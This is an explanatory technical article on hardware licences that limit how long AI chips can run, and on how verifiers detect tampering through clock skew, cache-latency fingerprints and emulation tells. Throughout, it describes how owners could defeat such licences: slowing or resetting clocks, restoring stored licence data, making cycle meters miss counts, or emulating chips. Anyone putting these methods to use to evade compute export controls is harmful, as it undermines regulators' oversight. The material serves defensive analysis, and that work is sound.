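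A 90-day licence lasts 90 ÷ 0.92 = 97.8 days if the owner slows the clock by 8%. If they set the clock back by 30 days just before the licence expires, it lasts 120 days, and they can do the same again a month later. If they can stop the clock while the device keeps working, the licence never expires. Stopping the clock while the device is switched off adds no running time, but a device that should have stopped working in June could still have weeks of use left in December.

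### How PlayReady checks dates

Video rental services had to enforce time limits on licences long before anyone proposed licences for AI chips. Many of them use PlayReady, Microsoft's system for protecting films and music. The viewer's device receives a licence containing the key that decrypts a film and the conditions for playing it. According to Microsoft's *License and Policies*, those conditions can include a begin date, an expiry date and a time limit that starts when the viewer first presses play. Before playing a film with an expiry date, the device must check that it has a trusted clock, that the clock is set, and that the date hasn't passed.

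Microsoft's *PlayReady Trusted Clocks* describes two acceptable kinds of clock. A Secure Clock is a hardware clock that resists tampering and gets its time from an approved service. Since PlayReady 4.5, the server that issues the licence can also supply the time. An Anti-rollback Clock can take its time from any source, but the device periodically checks that the clock has moved forward. A device with neither clock cannot use time-limited licences.

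The anti-rollback check stores the latest time seen and compares the clock with it. If the stored time is 10 March and the clock now reads 3 March, somebody has probably turned it back. An older Microsoft system for Windows Media files let the licence issuer choose the response. Microsoft's *Time Restrictions* lists one option that deletes the licence and another that disables it until the clock is right again. If the licence is only disabled, a customer whose clock was reset by a flat battery can recover it, but so can an attacker after a failed attempt.

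Remembering the last time seen doesn't help against a slow clock, or against one that the owner stops for a month and then moves forward by a second, because neither clock goes backward.

The stored time is also only as safe as the memory that holds it. Microsoft's *Best Practices for License Policies* describes a user who rents one film in August and another in September, then copies all of PlayReady's stored data. Later the user sets the clock back to 1 August and restores the copy. The device has no record of any later date, so both films play. If each licence also has a begin date, the September film won't play with an August clock. The user could keep a separate copy of the data for each period, but that becomes a nuisance as the collection grows.

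Begin dates would be much less effective for AI chips than for films, because any valid chip licence unlocks the whole chip, while a film licence unlocks only one film. An owner who could restore the chip's August data and set its clock to August could reuse the August licence every month. A chip therefore has to keep its record of past times or used licences in memory that the owner cannot restore from a copy.

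PlayReady's third defence is a check on the server. Newer devices send their clock reading with each licence request, and in Microsoft's example the server refuses the request if the reading is more than an hour out. An untampered quartz clock with a skew of 50 ppm would take more than two years to reach that limit, while a clock running 8% slow would reach it in twelve and a half hours. But the server checks the clock only when the device requests a licence, so an owner could pass by correcting the clock just before each request.

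A device also needs a rule for what to do when its clock has lost the time. Microsoft's Windows Media system allowed a grace period, set to zero by default, during which the device estimated the time from its last known secure time. That estimate can only be too early, so any grace period favours the owner.

### A licence for 10¹⁵ clock cycles

The best-known proposal of this kind for AI chips is offline licensing. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes it as requiring chips to hold time-limited licences that an authority periodically renews. However, Petrie's design for existing chips, in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (2024), grants a number of clock cycles and uses no dates.

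Each licence contains that number, the identity of one chip and a licence number, all signed by a regulator. The chip's firmware, the low-level software that the manufacturer signs, then does the following:

1. When the chip starts or its allowance runs out, the firmware looks for a licence with a valid signature, the right chip identity and a higher licence number than any it has used before.
2. If it finds none, the chip refuses to compute.
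3. If it finds one, it permanently records the licence number and adds the cycles to the allowance.
4. It subtracts cycles while the chip runs, and when the allowance reaches zero it halts the chip and goes back to step 1.

Petrie's example licence is for 10¹⁵ cycles. He gives no clock frequency, but at 2 GHz it would last

10¹⁵ ÷ (2 × 10⁹ per second) = 500,000 seconds

or about 5.8 days. A chip that ran all year would need 63 of them.

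This licence has no date to compare with a clock, so setting a clock back has no effect. Fitting a slower crystal gains no computing power either, because it slows both the processor and the meter.

Petrie chose cycles mainly for practical reasons. Cycle counts approximate time in use, every AI chip can record them, and the aim was only to switch chips on or off. He also notes that AI chips probably have several hardware clocks, which the firmware could compare for signs of tampering.

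The chip marks a licence as used before it does any work, so an owner who cuts the power cannot start the same licence again. But an honest owner whose power fails also loses the time left on the licence. One day into the example licence, that would be almost five days of running time.

To keep the remaining allowance through a power cut, the chip would have to save it regularly in protected memory. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, discuss using counters that can only go up for this purpose. They suggest, among other things, adding a fixed amount to the usage count at every start. If the chip saved its count once an hour and added an hour's worth of cycles at each start, the owner could never gain usage by cutting the power. An honest owner would lose at most an hour each time, or 0.7% of the example licence.

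Protected memory may be scarce, though. Petrie suggests recording used licences in spare fuses, tiny links that the chip can blow but never restore, and guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of them. If each licence uses one fuse, 100 fuses would last about 19 months at 2 GHz, and less if the chip often restarts. For 100 fuses to last five years, each licence would have to cover about 18 days. A chip could then keep running for up to 18 days after the regulator refused to renew its licence.

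### Comparing the meter with other clocks

To get more computing power than a cycle licence allows, an owner has to make the meter miss cycles that the processor uses. Petrie mentions tampering with signal wires as one way to do this, and suggests taking several readings and checking that they agree as a defence. He adds that a failed check would need a destructive consequence, such as losing the rest of the current licence, because otherwise the owner could keep trying.

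Petrie doesn't specify how to compare the readings. The simplest method would be to predict the count from a second clock:

expected cycles = average frequency × time on the second clock

A processor running at 2 GHz completes 7.2 trillion cycles in an hour. If the meter shows 3.6 trillion, it may have missed half of them, or the processor may have run at half speed. AI chips routinely change speed with load and temperature, so the firmware would also need a trustworthy record of the frequency setting.

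Like any comparison between clocks on the same chip, this one would miss a change that slows both equally. That is a serious gap for a dated licence but matters much less for a cycle licence, because there the comparison mainly has to detect a meter that has stopped following the processor.

A chip could also take the second reading from something other than a clock. O'Gara and colleagues list options including energy use, memory traffic and arithmetic operations. If the meter missed half the cycles, the energy used per counted cycle would appear to double. But energy use also varies a lot with the type of work, so this check would reveal only large omissions.

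A regulator might notice failed checks from the number of licences a chip requests. Running at 2 GHz all year would use up at most 63 of the example licences. If the chip requests 90, it has been losing allowances to restarts, failed checks or both. An unreliable power supply would produce the same pattern, so the regulator would need a report from the chip to distinguish power problems from failed checks.

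### Saving up cycles

An owner can also save cycles for later without tampering. Suppose a chip receives enough licences to run all year but works only half the time. After a year its owner has six months of running time in reserve, which the chip could use even after the regulator stopped issuing licences. Petrie proposes requiring the chip to send a signed report that it has used its earlier licences before it can get more.

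Petrie and Aarne (2025) also note in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that an operator could secretly leave a chip idle to save up usage time, and they suggest usage reports as a partial remedy. A report can show that the allowance is unused, but not whether the operator is hoarding it or just had little work to run.

An expiry date on each licence would limit the reserve directly. If the example licences expired after 30 days, an owner who received them as needed could never hold more than about five. O'Gara and colleagues give this as a reason to put a real-time clock on the chip. But the chip would then need a trustworthy date, which the cycle licence does not require.

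### Counting operations

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposed a design with no permanent record and no clock to falsify. It would spread thousands of small circuits called security blocks across a new chip. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as addition or routing data, and has its own allowance. The allowance starts at zero when the power comes on and, once topped up, goes down by one with each operation the block permits. When the allowance is zero, the block does not perform its function.

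To get a new allowance, a block generates a random nonce, and the authority signs a licence for that nonce only. The licence stops working when the nonce changes, so the block doesn't need a record of used licences, and the owner can't store licences for later use. The allowance itself disappears when the power goes off. The owner could try to build up a large allowance on an idle chip by requesting one licence after another, but the authority would see the requests.

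Stopping the chip's clock preserves the usage allowance but also stops the chip's work. To run a chip without permission, an owner would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them, whereas one successful attack might be enough to defeat a firmware meter. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of a chip the size of NVIDIA's H100. The blocks could also contain detectors that reset the allowance to zero when they sense a sudden voltage disturbance.

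The main burden is issuing the licences. In calculating how often a nonce might repeat, Petrie assumes 1,000 blocks per chip, a million chips, and two licences per block per day. That comes to two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. After a power failure, every block in a data centre would need a new licence before its chip could do anything.

The design also depends on the nonces being unpredictable. Petrie would generate them with ring oscillators, but an owner might disturb the oscillators to make a nonce repeat, then reuse the licence issued for it. He therefore suggests combining several sources of randomness, and giving some blocks a permanent counter instead. With daily licences, the counter would need about 2,000 one-time memory bits to last five years.

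Petrie suggests that licences should be valid for days, so that chips can keep working through a network failure. A licence that counts operations can only set a minimum duration. For example, if a block can perform a billion operations a second and the authority wants to allow two days at full speed, the allowance is about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ operations. If the chip uses that block only a tenth of the time, the same allowance lasts 20 days. The authority therefore knows how many more operations the block can perform, but not when it will reach the limit.

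### A clock inside a sealed enclosure

The proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would give an AI chip a protected clock. It would also add a small processor that checks whether the chip is following agreed rules, and an enclosure that protects both from tampering. An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), calls for a real-time clock that the tamper detection covers and that resists attacks aimed at clocks. The memo doesn't specify how accurate the clock must be, but an ordinary crystal would be accurate enough for a dated licence if nobody could interfere with it.

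How much protection the enclosure gives depends on what is inside it. Petrie and Aarne consider enclosures around a single chip, a circuit board, a server tray or a whole rack. An enclosure around the chip alone would leave the crystal on the board exposed. A larger enclosure would cover the crystal, but engineers might have to open it to repair other parts.

Even if the crystal is sealed in, the owner can still heat the enclosure or disturb its power supply. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a clock that continually corrects its rate for temperature and pressure. If its sensors detected something abnormal, the chip could delete the private keys it uses for licensing or to identify itself, a much harsher penalty than losing a few days' allowance. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, one false alarm per thousand chips each year would disable 100 working chips.

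The clock also needs constant power, even during shipping and storage. The memo suggests batteries or a powered shipping container, and a fail-safe for when the power runs out. In its most drastic example, a circuit that needs electricity holds back a small destructive charge, so a complete loss of power would destroy the chip. In a milder version, a chip that had lost the time could stay locked until it received a signed time in answer to a fresh nonce.

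In Petrie and Aarne's licensing scheme, a chip stops if it has run too long without a new licence, as measured by either a secure clock or a cycle counter. Each licence specifies the oldest version of the rules that the chip may use, so regular renewal forces owners to install updates. With a three-month licence, an owner can put off an update for three months, or about a week longer if the clock runs 8% slow.

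### Time, cycles or operations

All three kinds of limit depend on firmware or circuits that the owner cannot replace. Petrie and Aarne warn that a precisely timed voltage disturbance can make some chips accept unauthorised firmware. An owner who managed this could ignore a date limit as easily as a count limit, and the chip might also send false reports. The comparison below assumes that the firmware is genuine.

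| Limit | What it measures | What defeats it | Evidence left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | Time since the regulator issued the licence, whether or not the chip is working | Setting back, slowing or stopping the clock | A reading earlier than the last one stored, or a wrong time in the next report; a slow clock leaves none while the chip is offline |
| Clock cycles | How long the processor has run, adjusted for its speed | Making the meter miss cycles | Disagreement with other meters, and possibly physical marks |
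| | | Saving unused licences | Low usage in the chip's reports, but no sign of tampering |
| Operations | How often the chip has done a particular kind of work | Disabling the meter, or using circuits that it doesn't cover | Possibly physical marks, or more energy use or memory traffic than the count explains |

The units are far apart in size. Petrie and Aarne give the H100's top speed as about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple integer operations per second. A licence for 10¹⁵ such operations would therefore last half a second, whereas one for 10¹⁵ cycles lasts almost six days. (Each of Petrie's security blocks counts only its own operations, so its allowance would last much longer.)

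An owner can also legitimately get more computation out of some licences. The owner of a chip with a dated licence can run it day and night, and under a cycle licence, better software can double the work done per cycle without any change to the meter. Only a count of operations closely tracks the amount of computation, and it needs meters that cover every useful path through the chip. Petrie recommends auditing the chip's layout to check that each path passes through several security blocks.

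Calendar time is the natural choice for a regulator that mainly wants to be able to stop chips by a certain date, but it requires a clock that the owner cannot tamper with. Cycles are easier to protect, and a chip in constant use will use up its allowance on a fairly predictable day. Operations are the least suitable of the three, because a lightly used chip can keep going for a long time.

A licence could also set two limits, for example 5.2 × 10¹⁵ cycles (30 days at 2 GHz) and an expiry date 30 days away. An owner who stopped the real-time clock could use the cycles after the expiry date but would not gain any more. If they interfered with the cycle meter instead, the chip would still stop on the expiry date. The two meters would have to be separate. If the chip calculated the date by dividing its cycle count by the processor's frequency, an owner who made the meter miss cycles would also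 make the date fall behind.

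## Identifying a device remotely by its clock skew

An owner who slows a chip's clock to extend a time-limited licence leaves no evidence while the chip is offline. Once the chip sends reports again, a verifier can compare their timestamps with its own clock and calculate the chip's skew. If the skew has changed since the chip left the factory, somebody may have replaced the crystal, or the readings may now come from a different clock. The strength of that evidence depends on how steady a device's skew is, how much skews differ between devices, and how precisely an outsider can measure them. Most of what is known comes from research, begun by Kohno and colleagues in 2005, on recognising ordinary computers over the internet without their owners' help.

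### From timestamps to a skew

The method needs clock readings that a computer sends during normal use, which Kohno and colleagues found in TCP, the protocol behind most web and email traffic. Many operating systems add a 32-bit timestamp to every TCP packet so the two ends can measure network delay. The timestamp comes from a counter that usually starts at zero when the machine boots and advances at a fixed rate, between once and 1,000 times a second. Anyone on the network path can record these timestamps without sending the device anything. Windows 2000 and XP left them out of connections they started, but a website could obtain them by putting a timestamp in its own reply, which broke the protocol's rules.

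The calculation has five steps:

1. For each packet i, record its timestamp Tᵢ and the time tᵢ at which it arrived by the measurer's clock.
2. Find the counter's nominal frequency, Hz. If it is unknown, plot the counts against the arrival times and round the slope to the nearest whole number.
3. Calculate the time since the first packet on each clock, and subtract one from the other to get the observed offset.
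4. Plot the observed offsets and draw the line that lies on or above every point while staying as close to them as possible.
5. Read the slope of that line, which is the skew.

In symbols, the third step is

xᵢ = tᵢ − t₁

yᵢ = (Tᵢ − T₁) ÷ Hz − xᵢ

where yᵢ is the observed offset after xᵢ seconds. Suppose a counter with a nominal frequency of 100 Hz reads 5,000 in the first packet and 365,018 in one that arrives an hour later. The device's clock has advanced 3,600.18 seconds in 3,600, so the observed offset is 0.18 seconds and the skew is about 50 ppm.

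For the fourth step, the computer looks for the slope α and height β that minimise the average of

αxᵢ + β − yᵢ

over all packets, on the condition that αxᵢ + β ≥ yᵢ for every one of them. Mathematicians call a problem of this form a linear program. With only two unknowns it is easy to solve, and the computing time grows only in proportion to the number of packets.

### Why ordinary regression fails

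Least-squares regression, the usual way to fit a line, fits one through the middle of the points. That works when errors are as likely to push a point up as down, but network delay can only push it down. A packet that waits in a queue arrives with an old timestamp, which makes the device's clock look further behind than it is. A constant delay would lower every point equally and leave the slope unchanged, but queueing delay varies, so it can change the slope of the fitted line.

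Take a clock with a skew of 50 ppm and five packets, one of which waits an extra 100 milliseconds:

| Time since first packet | Extra delay | Observed offset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| 1,000 s | 0 ms | 50 ms |
| 2,000 s | 0 ms | 100 ms |
| 3,000 s | 100 ms | 50 ms |
| 4,000 s | 0 ms | 200 ms |

Least squares gives a slope of 40 ppm. The upper line passes through the other four points and gives the correct 50.

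One late packet among thousands hardly changes the slope that regression produces, but if the network gets steadily busier for hours, that slope will be too low however many packets there are. The upper line is still right as long as a few packets near the start and the end of the measurement get through quickly.

An owner who controls the cable can make sure that none do. A verifier that requests readings has an advantage over one that only listens, because each request and its answer limit the offset from above as well as below. The true line has to pass between each pair of limits, and the range of slopes that fit gives the uncertainty of the verifier's estimate.

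### Tests on real machines

Kohno and colleagues measured 69 apparently identical PCs in a student computer room for 38 days to find out whether similar computers have different skews. A machine in a nearby building opened a connection to each PC at random intervals of up to five minutes. The skews ranged from −5.94 to 49.28 ppm. Some PCs were easy to tell apart and others were not. If the measurements are good to about 1 ppm, a 55 ppm range is too narrow to separate all 69 machines.

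Each PC's skew was fairly steady. The highest and lowest daily estimates for the same machine differed by 0.71 ppm on average and by 5.32 ppm at most. With half-day estimates, the average difference rose to 2.28 ppm. Much of this variation may be measurement error, because timestamps on these PCs advanced only ten times a second. An error of a tenth of a second is 2.3 ppm over 12 hours and 1.2 ppm over 24. Kohno and colleagues also thought the skews would have looked steadier with more frequent packets.

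They then took one laptop to homes, university networks and a public library, with connections on both coasts of North America. The laptop's skew estimates were all within 0.67 ppm of each other. In another test, machines in North America, Europe and Asia measured the laptop at the same time. Their estimates agreed to within 0.56 ppm, except for one from a machine in India with a round-trip time of more than 300 milliseconds.

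That agreement depends on the measurers having accurate clocks, because the method measures the device's skew relative to the measurer's. If the measurer's clock runs 10 ppm fast, a device with a skew of 30 ppm appears to have a skew of 20 ppm. *A methodology to identify identical single-board computers based on hardware behavior fingerprinting* (2021) lists this as a weakness of network methods, which it describes as needing the same observer throughout. Kohno and colleagues largely avoided the problem by using measurers that kept their clocks synchronised, and a regulator could do the same.

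The verifier also has to read the same clock every time. One of the 2005 test computers, running FreeBSD, had a skew of about 68 ppm in its TCP timestamps and about 80 ppm in its system clock. The laptop's skew under Windows changed when the laptop switched to battery power. The crystal had not changed in either case.

### What six bits of information can do

To study a more varied population of computers, Kohno and colleagues used a two-hour recording of traffic on a major US internet link. They estimated each computer's skew from the first hour, the second hour and the whole recording, and accepted it if the three estimates agreed to within 1 ppm. More than half of the computers that were active for at least 30 minutes in each hour passed this test. The researchers sorted the accepted skews into steps of 1 ppm, put the computers with inconsistent estimates in a separate group, and calculated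 that knowing a computer's group gives an observer at least six bits of information.

Six bits can distinguish 2⁶ = 64 equally common values. If 100,000 chips were spread evenly over 64 values, each value would belong to

100,000 ÷ 64 ≈ 1,560 chips

Giving every chip its own skew value would take almost 17 bits. Within a range of 60 ppm, the values would be 0.0006 ppm apart, which is less than a thousandth of the average spread in a lab PC's daily skew estimates.

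Later work found much the same limit. *A Survey on Device Behavior Fingerprinting* (Sánchez Sánchez, Jorquera Valero and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2012 study in which Lanze and colleagues used five laptops to measure the clock skew of 388 wireless access points. All the skews were within ±30 ppm, which they attributed to the suppliers' quality standards. That range contains 60 steps of 1 ppm, which gives just under six bits of identifying information even if the devices are spread evenly across it. Lanze and colleagues concluded that skew narrows down the possible devices but cannot identify one by itself.

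A fleet of 100,000 AI chips could be harder to tell apart, because the boards may all use the same type of crystal. If most of their clock skews were within 10 ppm of each other, as those of servers often are, about 10,000 chips would fall in each 1 ppm interval.

The signing key already identifies a licensed chip, so a verifier seldom needs to pick one out of 100,000 by its skew. Skew is more useful for checking whether that chip still has the same clock. If somebody replaced the crystal with a random one, and 64 skew values were equally common, the new skew would match the old one about once in 64 times, so the measurement would catch about 98% of replacements. An owner who tried many crystals, or who imitated the old skew electronically, would have better odds of escaping detection.

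One of the 2005 experiments shows how much clock skew can add to other evidence. Kohno and colleagues took two recordings of the same link eight days apart and disguised the addresses in the first. They then tried to match computers across the two by looking for machines that had been running eight days longer in the second. This gave 4,613 pairs, of which 58% were correct. When they also required the skews to agree to within 3 ppm, and used them to refine the running times, 2,170 pairs remained, of which 88% were correct. Wrong pairs fell from 1,953 to 268, but correct pairs also fell, from 2,660 to 1,902, so a strict skew test can reject many true matches.

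For forensic work, they expected the method to be most useful for showing that a device was not involved in something. Many devices share the same skew, so a match is weak evidence, but a difference of 30 ppm is hard to explain if both readings come from the same uncorrected clock.

However, the skew identifies the oscillator, and only indirectly the chip. If eight accelerators on a board take their timing from one crystal, they all have the same skew. A technician who replaces a faulty board also changes a chip's skew without intending to cheat.

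Kohno and colleagues also mention that a manufacturer could build devices with large or unusual skews to make them easier to track. They considered this mostly of academic interest, but a maker of licensed chips could do it fairly cheaply by ordering crystals with a wider range of frequencies. Fewer devices would then have matching skews by accident, though an owner could still copy a skew on purpose.

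### How long a measurement takes

Polčák and Franková (2015), in *Clock-Skew-Based Computer Identification*, derived a simple formula for the error. The upper line rests on at least two points. If the delays of those two packets differ by Δε and the packets are Δt apart, then

error in the skew = Δε ÷ Δt

With 10 milliseconds of jitter, reaching a precision of 1 ppm takes

0.01 s ÷ 0.000001 = 10,000 s

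or about 2 hours 47 minutes. In that time, two clocks whose skews differ by 1 ppm move apart by 10 milliseconds, as much as the jitter. If the verifier measures the clocks separately and both estimates could be wrong in opposite directions, it would have to wait twice as long to be sure of telling them apart.

Measurements are usually much quicker than this, because the upper line rests on the fastest packets and their delays tend to be similar. Polčák and Franková made 24,071 measurements in their laboratory and noted when each estimate came within 1 ppm of its final value and stayed there:

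| Source of the timestamps | Settled within one minute | Settled later |
|---|---|---|
| TCP packets | 97.3% | – |
| JavaScript in a web browser | 53.4% | 96.9% within 3.5 minutes |
| A Python program | 2.8% | 95.1% within 6 minutes |

The Python timestamps had by far the finest resolution but took longest to give a good estimate. The program took a varying amount of time to prepare and send its message after reading the clock, which has the same effect as network jitter. A security chip that reads its clock before a slow signing operation would have the same problem. If the signing time varied by half a second, reaching a precision of 1 ppm could take almost six days. A verifier would do better with a chip whose signing time is constant, even if it is long.

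The evidence clearly suggests that a stable estimate of clock skew depends more on how long the measurement lasts than on how many packets it collects. Sharma, Hussain and Saran (2012), in *Experience with heterogenous clock skew based device fingerprinting*, tested a network of 212 devices and concluded that a stable estimate needs at least 70 packets. Polčák and Franková (2014), in *On Reliability of Clock-skew-based Remote Computer Identification*, objected that a fast connection can deliver 70 packets in 861 microseconds. In that time, a clock with a skew of 100 ppm gains 86 nanoseconds, far too little to show in timestamps that advance every millisecond. They also took one recording and thinned it from a packet every second to a packet every minute. The estimate then took four to six minutes to settle instead of two, even though it had only a sixtieth of the packets. In the later laboratory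 tests, only 0.35% of the TCP measurements settled within 70 packets. Relying on time more than packets suits a licensing scheme, in which each chip might send only a few reports a day.

Rounded timestamps can make measuring clock skew much slower. If a device reports its time in whole seconds, measuring the skew to a precision of 1 ppm takes up to 11.6 days. A verifier that can send requests at any time can shorten this by timing them to find the moment when the reading changes. Polčák and Franková credit this technique to Zander and Murdoch.

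Measuring for longer eventually stops helping much. After a day, 10 milliseconds of jitter causes only 0.12 ppm of error, and changes in the crystal's temperature are likely to cause more.

### What NTP does to the evidence

In 2005, a computer's TCP timestamps could reveal its clock skew even when NTP kept its system clock synchronised. Switching on NTP did not change the rate of the timestamps on the laptop running Linux or Windows, or on a test machine running FreeBSD.

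That changed within a decade. Polčák, Jirásek and Matoušek (2014), in *Comment on "Remote Physical Device Fingerprinting"*, repeated the method with their own software. They confirmed that it could identify computers, but found that it no longer worked on Linux machines running NTP. The crystals in these machines still had different skews, but the timestamps no longer showed them because the system's time corrections now applied to the timestamps as well.

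Polčák and Franková then worked out which timestamps the corrections affect:

| Timestamp | Effect of time corrections |
|---|---|
| TCP, Linux | Gradual corrections change the rate; sudden ones have no effect |
| TCP, FreeBSD | NTP changes the rate |
| TCP, Windows | None, but Windows does not send these timestamps by default |
| TCP, Apple systems | Apparently none, but the rate is off by hundreds or thousands of ppm and keeps changing |
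| Written by an application | Always affected |

They could not find the cause of the Apple devices' behaviour. Application timestamps from the same devices had a normal skew.

A clock correction can also look like tampering. One Linux computer ran a program that gradually corrected its clock once an hour. The clock's skew was about 354 ppm between corrections and 146 ppm during one of them. A verifier that saw only the timestamps might conclude that somebody was repeatedly interfering with the oscillator.

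Polčák and Franková monitored the traffic of their university faculty, excluding Windows machines. One afternoon they found 646 active hosts, of which 223 (34.5%) had skews within 1 ppm of zero. They attribute this to NTP. Most of the other skews were also fairly close to zero, as expected, since crystal makers aim for the nominal frequency. If 34.5% of a fleet of 100,000 chips had an apparent skew of zero, measuring zero would leave 34,500 candidates. Data centres generally keep all their servers synchronised, so the proportion there could be close to 100%.

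The main finding of 2005 still holds despite these criticisms, since nobody has shown that crystals have become identical or unstable. But the criticisms do show that a verifier can't rely on just any timestamps a machine sends. Synchronisation software usually saves its estimate of the clock's error in a file, so the information still exists on the machine, but the owner can edit the file.

Timestamps can help identify a computer even when its clock is being corrected. Polčák and Franková noticed that when NTP adjusted a computer's clock, the apparent skew changed at about the same time on all the network addresses the computer was using, and they used these simultaneous changes to link addresses that belonged to one machine. The timing of a machine's traffic can also reveal its skew. Kohno and colleagues studied one computer that sent its packets in regular bursts, and calculated the frequency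 of the bursts from the arrival times alone. The strongest frequency was 25.00439 Hz, where an exact clock would have given 25 Hz. This implies a skew of 175.6 ppm, close to the 175.2 ppm calculated from the computer's TCP timestamps.

### Fingerprints of GPUs

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have measured the clock skews of a large group of AI accelerators. The nearest attempts compared clocks within each computer, which avoids network delay. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues report that in 2007 Salo used the processor's timestamp counter to measure the real-time clocks and sound cards of 38 PCs, and could distinguish the PCs in 98.5% of cases by their real-time clocks and in 93.3% by their sound cards.

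Nakibly, Shelef and Yudilevich (2015), in *Hardware Fingerprinting Using HTML5*, tried to do the same with graphics processors. A web page can't read a GPU's clock directly, so they had the GPU draw complicated 3D scenes and counted how many frames it completed in five seconds, as measured by the CPU's clock. Across 130 computers, the most demanding scene gave 5.14 bits of information. Nine desktops with the same hardware and software drew between 177 and 249 frames, and each machine's result was consistent across tests.

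Clock skew cannot explain differences of that size. A GPU clock that runs 50 ppm fast would draw only about 0.01 extra frames for every 200. Nakibly and colleagues acknowledge that their test mainly measured the GPU's performance, which also depends on the browser and the driver. Detecting a change of 1 ppm by counting frames would take about seven hours at 40 frames a second, and the drawing speed would have to stay constant to within 1 ppm throughout.

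Later researchers have mostly stopped looking for skew and instead deliberately measure variations in performance. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) has a GPU draw several points at once, giving one of its execution units a slow task and the rest trivial ones. The total time depends on the speed of the chosen unit, and repeating the test for each unit builds a profile of the GPU. In *CPU-Auth* (2024), Swift runs bursts of heavy computation and times a fixed task to trace how a processor changes speed under load. He collected over 50,000 traces, but only 225 devices provided the two or more needed to test whether a device matches itself. His method also loads every thread of the processor, which would interfere with other work on the machine.

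The most relevant result for data centres is in Alpay and Başaran (2026), *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*. The L40 is a data-centre GPU with 142 processing units that share a cache, a store of recently used data. They timed how long each unit takes to fetch data from different parts of the cache, and the times ranged from 222 to 339 clock cycles. Two L40s had almost identical average times, at 277.5 and 277.8 cycles, but the patterns across their units were quite different, and a classifier told the two cards apart every time. The pattern did not change after an hour at full load.

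Two cards are too few to show whether 100,000 would all have different patterns. But the pattern seems much more likely than skew to distinguish that many cards, because it consists of 142 separate measurements. After correcting for the small difference between the cards' averages, the units' times typically differed between the cards by about 12 cycles, while repeated measurements of the same unit varied by less than 0.01 cycles.

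A cache pattern gives no direct information about timekeeping, because its times are counted in the GPU's own clock cycles and a crystal that slowed the whole chip equally would leave them unchanged. The pattern complements skew because it depends on the silicon, while skew depends on the crystal. If the skew moved by 20 ppm while the pattern stayed the same, the chip would probably be the original one with a different crystal or an unusual temperature. If both changed, the verifier would have reason to suspect that someone had copied the signing key to another chip. The owner's software could also record a genuine pattern and replay it, so trusted firmware would have to make the measurement.

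### Readings a verifier should ask for

Kohno and colleagues had to work with whatever a computer sent to everybody. A verifier of licensed chips can specify the contents of its reports, and the problems with jitter, rounding and NTP suggest what to include:

| Reading | Purpose |
|---|---|
| A signed hardware counter value that no time correction has altered | Shows the oscillator's own rate |
| The counter's nominal frequency, and any multiplier or offset that software has applied | Converts the count into seconds and reveals changes made by a hypervisor |
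| Counts of resets and restarts | Show where one continuous series of readings ends and the next begins |
| The system clock at the same moment | Shows what corrections the machine has applied |
| The temperature near the crystal | Helps to separate heat from tampering |
| The verifier's own times for sending the request and receiving the answer | Limit the effect of delay |

The counter value matters most. A system clock reading cannot replace it, because NTP may already have removed the skew. The counter should advance at least once a millisecond, and the chip should read it at a fixed point in the signing process. Two readings taken a day apart, with round trips of 10 milliseconds, would then give the average skew to within about ±0.12 ppm. More frequent readings would show whether the rate had changed during the day.

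The verifier also needs earlier readings from the same chip for comparison. The manufacturer could take the first set before the sale, preferably at several temperatures and with the chip on its final board. If the verifier waits until the chip is in the owner's building, the first readings may come from a replacement crystal.

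## What reported time shows about emulation and suspended operation

Factory readings are useful only if the later readings come from a physical chip. An owner who had secretly sold a chip might replace it with a program that answers the verifier, and that program would have to produce believable clock readings. Or the owner might keep the chip but suspend it for a while, perhaps to move it or stop its licence clock. Either emulation or suspension could leave traces in the reported time.

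### Simulated computers in 2005

Kohno and colleagues tested whether clock skew could expose simulated machines. They ran honeyd, a program that makes one computer look like many on a network, usually as a decoy for attackers. They used it to simulate 100 Linux and 100 Windows XP machines on one server. Two standard tools for identifying operating systems could not distinguish the simulated machines from real ones.

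Their clocks did give them away. All 200 had a skew of about zero in their TCP timestamps. In another type of message, which reports the system clock, all 200 had nearly the same positive skew. The 69 real PCs in the computer room had covered a range of 55 ppm. The simulated clocks also moved together, which the real ones had not. (The simulator had got a simpler detail wrong as well: its Windows timestamps advanced twice a second instead of ten times.)

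When honeyd's author heard about this, he changed the program to give each simulated machine a random skew from a bell-shaped distribution. The TCP timestamps no longer showed identical skews, but the skews were still relative to the server's clock, so correcting that clock could shift all the simulated clocks at once. The new version also left the system clocks closely synchronised and running far too fast.

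Virtual machines failed differently, with large clock skews that kept changing. Kohno and colleagues measured five copies of Linux for two hours under VMware Workstation, a program that runs several virtual machines on one PC. The skews exceeded 400 ppm, enough to put a clock almost three seconds out by the end of the test. The PC's own clock did not behave like this. A likely cause is that the virtual machines kept time by counting timer interrupts, and a busy PC delivers some of those late or not at all.

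### Why a virtual clock can now look genuine

Little of this evidence would help detect a modern virtual machine. According to Bettinger and colleagues, recent Intel processors advance their timestamp counter at a fixed rate regardless of core speed, and a hypervisor can let a virtual machine read that counter directly. The virtual machine then has the skew of the server's crystal, which is as small and steady as any other crystal's. Two virtual machines on one server will have the same skew, but this doesn't distinguish them from genuine hardware, because eight accelerators that share a crystal will also have the same skew.

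Near-zero skews are no longer suspicious. In a data centre where NTP corrects every clock, hundreds of real machines can look like the simulated hosts of 2005. Clocks that move in step are still a useful sign that hosts share one machine, because separate machines usually receive their corrections at slightly different times.

An emulator, a program that imitates hardware, can calculate its clock readings instead of taking them from a realistic clock. To imitate a 1 GHz counter with a skew of 12 ppm, it multiplies the seconds since its supposed start by 1,000,012,000, so after one day it reports 86,401,036,800,000 counts. It can also use the formula for a crystal's error to add a plausible temperature effect and some ageing, separately for each of 10,000 imaginary chips. Although odd clock readings can expose a careless emulator, normal readings are not evidence that a chip exists.

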